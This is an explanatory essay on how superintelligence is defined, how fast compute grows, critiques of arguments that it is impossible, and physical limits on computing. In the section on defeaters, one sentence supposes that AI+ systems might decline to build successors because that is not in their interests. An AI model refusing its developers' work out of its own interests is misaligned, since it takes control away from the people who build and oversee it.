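# Whether humanity could build a superintelligence, and how soon

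## What would count as superintelligence, and where AI stands

A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Computer scientists since Alan Turing have expected machines to overtake people eventually, but for decades the field alternated between periods of enthusiasm and "AI winters", when hopes and funding fell sharply. That changed in the early 2010s, when far more computing power and a technique called deep learning began to give steady results. Some companies now openly aim to build a superintelligence. Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and building one is the sole purpose of a startup called Safe Superintelligence.

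Much of the disagreement about how soon superintelligence could arrive comes from forecasters predicting different things. The most common alternative to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. A forecaster who means AGI and one who means ASI can read the same evidence and name years far apart without contradicting each other.

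### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple processing units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into several stages, two of which produce most of a model's ability.

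The first is pretraining. Developers train the network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, and often images and sound, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the model useful. Developers show it good examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Automatic checks probably partly explain why current models have uneven abilities, since a computer can grade a million attempts at a programming problem, but nobody can grade that many attempts at running a company.

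Extra computation and software can also improve a model's performance when someone uses it. "Reasoning" models spend more computation on intermediate steps before they answer, which can produce a better answer from the same weights. Developers also wrap models in software, known as scaffolding, that lets them plan and use tools. The resulting system is called an agent. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the improvement since January 2025 has come from post-training and computation at the time of use than from making models bigger.

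### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power a developer has or uses to train a model, run it or test research ideas. Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The number of chips alone is a poor guide to progress because methods also improve. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 300 units of compute to reach some score and this year's needs 100, efficiency has tripled, and a company can now do with the same chips what used to take three times as many.

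Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives rough estimates of its growth. The compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and spending on chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The study assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a rate researchers first measured by tracking how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which the study rounds down to 10. At that pace, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years.

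The result is sensitive to the algorithmic factor. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate that puts this factor at 6, which makes the product 22.5 and the three-year total about 11,000. Effective compute is also only an input, and they leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to it or by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase.

### The rival definitions

Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the word, used it for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. Anyone testing an AI against this definition would have to decide which humans to compare it with and how far it must exceed them, though the definition is adequate for philosophy without those details.

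Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, proposed a more testable scheme in *Position*, which rates a system on breadth and depth. The depth levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional (at least the 99th) and Superhuman (better than every human). A system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it. The group declines to specify what fraction of tasks counts as "most" and expects it to be very high but below 100%. An ASI is a system that is Superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. Robotic skill counts in its favor but isn't required. The system must be shown to do the work, but it doesn't have to be deployed.

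Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match that definition to their Exceptional level, two levels above the Competent level that fits most other definitions.

Humans do their hardest work in groups, so Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI than beating every individual. They define AGI as a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in about a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means exceeding the results of 200,000 working years, roughly the effort of a whole research field or a large corporation, in at most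 about one year. An ASI must do this in virtually every domain, so AlphaFold doesn't qualify, although it predicts protein shapes better than any scientist. They place universal AI above ASI, as the theoretical upper limit of general intelligence. It has a mathematical definition, but no computer can run it exactly.

Forecasters interested in the speed of AI progress use milestones on the way to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, tracks two that often come up in arguments about dates. One is the superhuman AI researcher, or SAR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it, roughly, as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human AI researchers working without AI. The group's earlier technical definition, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds limits on computing power. Using 1% of the company's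 compute, the AI must match a staff made up entirely of top-level researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It must also be able to take over all the coding using 5% of the compute.

A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To give this definition a concrete test, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It should then be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once.

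Their definition of ASI goes further. The gap between the ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, with both gaps measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. Suppose the best human in some field is one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The ASI must then be another 9.5 above that, at 14.25. On a true bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach that level. No population will ever be large enough to check this, so the figure is best read as a stand-in for "a lot better" that a computer model can use.

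### One imagined system, three definitions

A hypothetical AI system beats every human at mathematics and programming, runs a company about as well as an average manager, and does other desk work as well as an ordinary professional. It cannot do laboratory work because it has no hands or access to a robot.

On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, this system is a Competent AGI, the second of five levels. Neither its exceptional mathematical ability nor its inability to do lab work changes that rating.

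By DeepMind's later bar, the system is an AGI but far from an ASI. Its management of the company is only average, and a large group of coordinated experts would do better, so it falls short of ASI whether or not lab work counts. It is less clear how much its inability to do physical work should matter. The bar covers virtually all domains of human activity, yet Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of robotics out of their study.

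The system might well qualify as a SAR, though, because AI research happens on computers and it can write all the code. It would also need research taste, which superhuman mathematical ability doesn't guarantee, since plenty of brilliant problem-solvers choose dull problems. If it does have that taste, it could take over the work of designing its successors despite being mediocre at business and useless at laboratory work, and its successors might have neither weakness.

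The same machine therefore counts as a modest AGI, falls short of ASI, and could be the start of runaway progress. It also shows a weakness in the TED-AI definition. An AI that works like an ordinary professional could arguably pass the jobs test by automating most remote jobs, without being better than a top expert at any of them. It helps to check both the label and the test behind it before comparing two forecasts.

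### People with AI are a moving yardstick

All these definitions compare machines with people, whose tools keep improving. Genewein and colleagues limit the humans in their comparison to 2010 technology, because otherwise people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. They also considered a stricter test, under which ASI arrives when a large group of humans can add virtually nothing to what the system does alone. They dropped it, partly because the bar could rise very high if people keep using AI to extend their own abilities.

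Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on whether the experts it is compared with are allowed to use it. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test, an unaided expert scores 60, and an expert using the model scores 85. The model is superhuman compared with the unaided expert but not with the aided one. If next year's model scores 90 and an expert using it scores 91, the model still isn't superhuman by the second standard, even though it has improved a lot and the expert adds only one point to its score.

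The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Morris and colleagues point out that anyone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the real alternative. To judge whether machines have surpassed human minds, a fixed baseline of unaided humans makes more sense, and the SAR definition includes one.

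The choice of people to compare AI with matters as much as the choice of tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This group is far easier to outperform than the skilled adults in the levels scheme, because someone in the top 1% of the general public at chemistry may be a middling chemist. They would let humans and machines use the same tools and would test the whole AI system, including its scaffolding. They acknowledge that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

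### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

One reason to expect machines to go past the human level instead of stopping near it is that an AI is a program, and people can do things to programs that they can't do to brains.

Copying is probably AI's biggest advantage over humans. A human surgeon takes well over a decade to train, and the next one starts from zero. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the chips allow, each with everything the original had learned. Operators can also pause a copy, back it up or move it to a better machine. Developers can store one copy's experience and replay it to train the others. Copies that are similar enough can even share weight adjustments directly, whereas humans are limited to sharing what they know through speech and writing.

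AI also has an advantage in speed. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. One cycle does far less than one thought, so this ten-million-fold difference doesn't measure how much faster a computer thinks, but current models can already take in several books in seconds. Their working memory can be much larger than a person's, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. Genewein and colleagues stress that all of these advantages grow with more compute, which a brain cannot add.

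On the other hand, analog hardware, which is closer to how brains work, could in principle use less energy than digital hardware. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that humans form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to. Numbers may also fail to make up for ability, since ten thousand average mathematicians will not necessarily find a proof that one great mathematician would. Still, Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AIs. The case for this looks strong, because even a system that only equals a typical person could do much more than one person if it ran as a million fast copies that shared what they learned.

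### Public models in December 2026

Today's publicly available models look a little like the imagined system. Researchers call their abilities "jagged" because they are superb at some hard tasks and poor at some easier ones. Anthropic's newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, November 9, 2026). Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026), and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Other systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and one translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Strengths and weaknesses differ between models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven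 fields, from chip design to law. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Models still struggle with ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

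## Testing the arguments that it cannot be built

People who call superintelligence impossible may mean any of three things. Some mean that no machine could reach it. Others mean that today's methods, chiefly neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, will never reach it, though other methods might. A third group means that humans will never build it in practice, because they can't get the necessary knowledge or because something will stop them. A common mistake is to argue that today's methods fall short and then conclude that no machine could ever succeed.

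Whether an argument rules out all machines or only today's methods matters a great deal to a forecast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster puts 5% on the claim that no machine could be superintelligent. If some machine could, she puts 30% on today's methods being a dead end. She gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if today's methods work, and 15% if they don't. Her overall chance for 2040 is 0.95 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15), or about 44%. Doubling her doubt about machines in general to 10% lowers this only to 42%, while doubling her doubt about today's methods to 60% lowers it to 31%. Even then, her chance that superintelligence arrives eventually could be as high as 95%, because a dead end would cause delay but wouldn't rule out another route.

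### The case that it is possible

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that superintelligence will arrive in three steps: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

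Every step of Chalmers's argument carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained, in a piece for the technology think tank IEET, that the condition covers anything that might get in the way, and that Chalmers wouldn't define his three kinds of AI. The published paper deals with most of this. It defines all three kinds and limits defeaters to things that stop a capable builder from building. If humans lack the ability, the argument fails, because a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater.

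One argument for the first step starts from the brain, which, like the heart, appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. If people can simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation will behave roughly as the brain does, and Chalmers counts anything that behaves as intelligently as a human as AI. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a perfect imitation of a brain could still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees but sets the matter aside, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. Forecasters' definitions also concern performance.

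To reject this argument, someone has to deny that the brain works mechanically or that people could ever copy its workings. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. But he sees little evidence for the strong form an objector would need, in which a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could reproduce, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat the possibility of non-biological intelligence as more a philosophical disagreement than a technical one, so engineers have no special authority on it.

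Chalmers's other argument for the first step is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The argument's weakness is that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, and anyone able to make the argument would have to live on a planet where that luck occurred. Still, if evolution produced intelligence mechanically, then a process can produce it without anyone having a theory of it.

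Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation alone may not be either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. With an extendible method, progress would stop at the human level only if that level happened to be near a maximum, and it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit.

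The step to AI++ is the weakest because it assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain leads instead to a 5% gain, then to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously but finds proportionate gains plausible. Even if he is wrong, ordinary research could still produce superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

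Some critics say that no single thing called intelligence exists, so machines can't have more of it than people do. Chalmers replies that the argument for superintelligence also works with a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that better programmers can create still better ones and that other important abilities improve along with programming.

### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

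In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject even the first of Chalmers's steps. The paper answers objections to a book they first published in 2022. They describe their position as strict materialism. They argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and mathematics can't adequately model a human being. Humans belong to a class they call complex systems, which evolve, depend on context, stay out of equilibrium and have no stable set of possible states. Faster computers wouldn't help, because nobody would have the right models to run on them.

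The technical core of the argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90%, of what she had. If everyone starts with $100, a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000 after 100 rounds, while the typical player has 52 cents.

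They argue that a machine learning model that does well on its training data is guaranteed to do well on later data only if both come from the same distribution. In their view, human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample of them is ever representative enough.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two common objections well. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem behind this doesn't show that training will find the right network, and it covers only fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs. The second, which many physicalists believe, is that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. That is a conjecture, and applying it to a brain would require specifying the state of roughly 10^26 particles and the environment they interact with.

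In this second answer, Landgrebe and Smith concede that their thesis is compatible with simulation in principle, but insist that nobody can obtain the necessary models. They conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but their argument could show at most that humans will never build such a machine in practice.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) made a similar criticism of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. The book claims that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but its evidence supports only the claim that no known mathematics can. It cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, since no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will ever stop. That result has been proved, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof about AGI in the book. It appeals instead to Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that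 the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have doubted on the same grounds that calculus would be invented.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the premise that builders need an adequate model of a human before they can match one. Rapaport denies this. Engineers build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith count as beyond exact analysis, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Brains evolved without anyone modeling them first. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If a brain can do that, they need to explain why a trained network can't. It isn't enough to say that a network's responses aren't guaranteed to be suitable, because people's responses aren't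 either.

To their credit, they make a prediction, which is that tests with constantly renewed material will show that models can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. They are right that some older tests were poor. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also concede that bad tests don't prove impossibility. But the prediction already looks wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because the conjecture was open, the AI couldn't simply have copied a proof from its training data.

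### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of mathematical rules is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be applied by a machine, then some true statement can't be proved from those rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes people superior to machines. He claimed that for any machine that proves theorems, he could construct a statement that the machine can't prove but that he can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that no computer program can reproduce human thought.

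To see that the statement is true, Lucas must know that the machine's rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. He may know this for a simple system, but nobody knows it for a system as complicated as a human mind, and people often contradict themselves. The machine can usually prove that if its rules are consistent, then the statement is true, which is about all that Lucas can justifiably claim.

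People seem to have the same kind of blind spot. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's results to language models, makes the general point that human reasoning has the same limit if it works as a finite formal system.

If Lucas were right, no machine of any kind could match a human mind in every respect. Penrose's argument would rule out only ordinary computers, and with them today's methods. He holds that the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses those processes too. Even Lucas's argument would not rule out superintelligence as forecasters define it, because a system could far exceed people at virtually all tasks and still be unable to prove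 a few peculiar statements about itself.

### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a mathematical proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

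The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a set length that chooses suitable behaviour a little more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all available behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours suitable in s. The fraction is the score from random guessing. If 50 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing scores 5%, and the program must score 5% plus a margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n, the size of the problem, grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. The group's result, which it calls the Ingenia theorem, is that the task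 is intractable even with these low requirements.

The proof shows that a successful learner could also solve a puzzle already known to be intractable. The puzzle supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of zero or one. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver must determine which. Someone with a general learner could feed it the labeled strings and see whether it finds a program that beats chance. A fast learner would therefore provide a fast solution to the puzzle, and no such solution should exist.

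The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. To solve the puzzle, a learner has to cope with any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr Ingenia's learner only has to cope with human behaviour, which is highly structured. A model of human chess moves, for instance, can rule out almost every illegal move in advance. The proof uses the same letter for both kinds of data and doesn't show that a learner that works on one would work on the other.

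To show that the proof fails, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. Every step still works, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof allows only patterns a computer can generate efficiently. But many of those patterns have nothing to do with people, such as the output of cryptographic hash functions, which designers make as hard to predict as they can.

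Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any algorithm, a claim a defender might use to argue that some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything else. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. Every learning method also has inductive biases, built-in leanings that suit some kinds of data better than others. A valid proof would probably have to address the possibility that some bias suits human behaviour very well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like cognition is feasible.

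If somebody did repair the proof, it would rule out learning human-like behaviour from examples of human behaviour, which would count against pretraining. It wouldn't rule out brain emulation, and it wouldn't obviously apply to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, where the reward doesn't depend on what people did. A superintelligence also doesn't have to be human-like. The theorem therefore supports a claim about current methods, although it is presented as a claim about creating human-level cognition in general.

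David Chapman, a researcher at MIT in the 1980s, proved a similar result, that no feasible, general method would let an AI plan for every contingency. He concluded more cautiously, according to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), that human-level AI might be possible in principle but that none of the approaches then available had much chance of achieving it.

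### Whether machines can form new concepts

Another argument is that today's models may be confined to concepts humans already have, because they train mainly on human writing. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as an "abstraction barrier", an idea they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. In their thought experiment, developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

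If they are right, the rapid rise in test scores probably shows that models are mastering what people already know how to ask and check, and it is little evidence of how fast they could go further. But the thought experiment is a bit unfair. A brilliant person locked in a library in 1600 wouldn't have arrived at general relativity either. Humanity needed telescopes, good clocks and three centuries of argument to get there, so a fair test would give the model instruments as well.

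The argument for a barrier depends on the premise that computation can't discover a new basic concept without a conscious being to connect symbols with the world. Lerchner's own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), argues instead that AI can simulate consciousness but can't have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends his argument, stresses that its target is machine consciousness. A machine that only simulated a physicist could still produce the physicist's discoveries, so the claim that a machine without consciousness can't discover new concepts needs a separate argument.

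Chess supplies a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recounts how researchers found concepts in it that human experts didn't have and taught them to four top grandmasters. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it very different from physics. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites the researcher Zahavy's argument that language models struggle with the kind of leap that led from Newton to general relativity. AI's new mathematical proofs don't settle the matter, because a proof can combine old concepts in a new way.

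*Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022) defends a much stronger version, based on the ideas of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. It holds that no AI will ever form a new concept, because only an immaterial intellect can. This would rule out every machine, but it will persuade only people who already deny that the brain is a machine.

The argument that machines only recombine what they started with can also apply to people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even humans can't learn fundamentally new concepts and must be born with most of the ones they have. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) replies that his argument misdescribes human thinking at several points, and that people do learn new concepts in an important sense. Anyone who uses the argument against machines needs to explain what people do differently.

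Without the premise that the intellect is immaterial, the barrier applies to systems that learn mainly from human concepts, so the argument supports a claim about current methods. Genewein and colleagues suggest that future systems might get past the barrier by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them against the physical world. That could be slow, because more computing power doesn't make a chemical reaction run faster, and self-improvement might then go only as fast as laboratory science. They also think the barrier might not hold back a large collective of AIs.

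### What could stop people who are able to build it

Humanity could be capable of building a superintelligence and still never do it. Some of Chalmers's defeaters are circumstantial, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might lose interest, or governments might ban the research. AI+ systems might decline to create their successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see that it isn't in their interests. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle, though he found it far from obvious that anything would get in the way.

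He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent such research because of the risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, since holding back would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. Genewein and colleagues see the same pressure from military and economic competition, but they also think that a large, visible accident could make further progress politically impossible. Unlike a mathematical limit, a ban lasts only as long as governments enforce it. A forecaster who expects a ban should lower the probabilities for the years when it is likely to hold and change the later ones less.

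## What physics, logic and mathematics rule out

Physical and mathematical limits apply to any intelligence, whatever its hardware. Genewein and colleagues list several and conclude that even a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. How much these limits matter to a forecast depends on how far they are above the human level. A limit just above that level would make superintelligence impossible, while a distant one would only determine where progress eventually stops. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even explosive growth in AI could level off near some upper limit, but that it might cover many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) first.

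### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase one bit, a single zero or one. Erasing turns two possible states into one, and because total disorder can't fall, the computer has to release heat into its surroundings. The minimum is:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Cooling the computer doesn't get around this limit, because the refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat into the warmer room.

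A human brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin. At that power and temperature, Landauer's bound allows at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. For a one-gigawatt data centre at 300 kelvin, the limit is about 3.5 × 10^29 a second.

How much computing the brain does is very uncertain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and started from synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

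He also tried scaling up from an image-recognition network, which needs about 10^10 FLOP per second to recognise ten pictures a second. He guessed what share of the brain does the same job, and from that estimated 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He gives the result little weight, and compares the guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, advertises 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers for a 100-megawatt data centre full of its current Rubin chips, which works out to 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work, the figure is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. These are peak figures, and real work loses time and energy to moving data, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic figure.

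A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 30 times Rubin's 16-bit peak. But across Carlsmith's range, the brain could be anything from a third as efficient as the chip to 3,000 times as efficient. A single Rubin chip does 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, four times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If he is right, raw arithmetic isn't the hard part. He warns that the right software may be very hard to create, that memory matters too, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it.

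### How much room chips have left

Chips built from standard circuits could become about 100,000 times more efficient than Rubin before they reach Landauer's limit. The limit allows 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, which is about 200 million for each of the 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP that Rubin performs per joule. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient standard circuits erase about 8n² bits when they multiply two n-bit numbers, so a 16-bit multiplication erases about 2,048 bits. Dividing 200 million by 2,048 gives about 100,000.

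Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of the inputs alongside the product can run backwards from its output, so it doesn't have to erase anything. In principle any computation can work this way, although experts still disagree about some of the overheads. For the same reason, the brain's energy use doesn't strictly cap the number of FLOPs a computer would need to match it.

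Today's chips don't use reversible circuits, and they face a nearer limit on energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated this limit by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. A transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and Ho and colleagues assume that even a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Their central estimate for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time. They think the factor could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000.

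For a one-gigawatt data centre, the figures compare as follows:

| Assumption | Operations per second | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chips, 16-bit peak | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 |
| Limit for silicon chips, 16-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | about 180 |
| Landauer's bound, standard 16-bit multiplier | 1.7 × 10^26 multiplications | about 100,000 |
| Landauer's bound, bits only | 3.5 × 10^29 erasures | not comparable |

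According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a 180-fold gain would take about 15 years and a 50-fold gain about 12. The silicon limit could therefore start to slow progress around 2040, too late to matter for many forecasts, but not all. The limit applies to computing per joule, while total computing also depends on how many chips and power plants people build. Ho and colleagues calculate that at their limit, a year of the world's energy use would power a training run of about 10^35 FLOP, roughly ten billion times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, its 2023 model.

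### Matter, memory and the speed of light

The remaining physical limits are too remote to matter much here. Bremermann's limit on computing speed comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system's energy limits how fast it can change. Dividing the energy of a mass, mc², by Planck's constant gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. A related calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which Carlsmith cites, allows a one-kilogram computer 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Nobody should expect such a computer to be built, because its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

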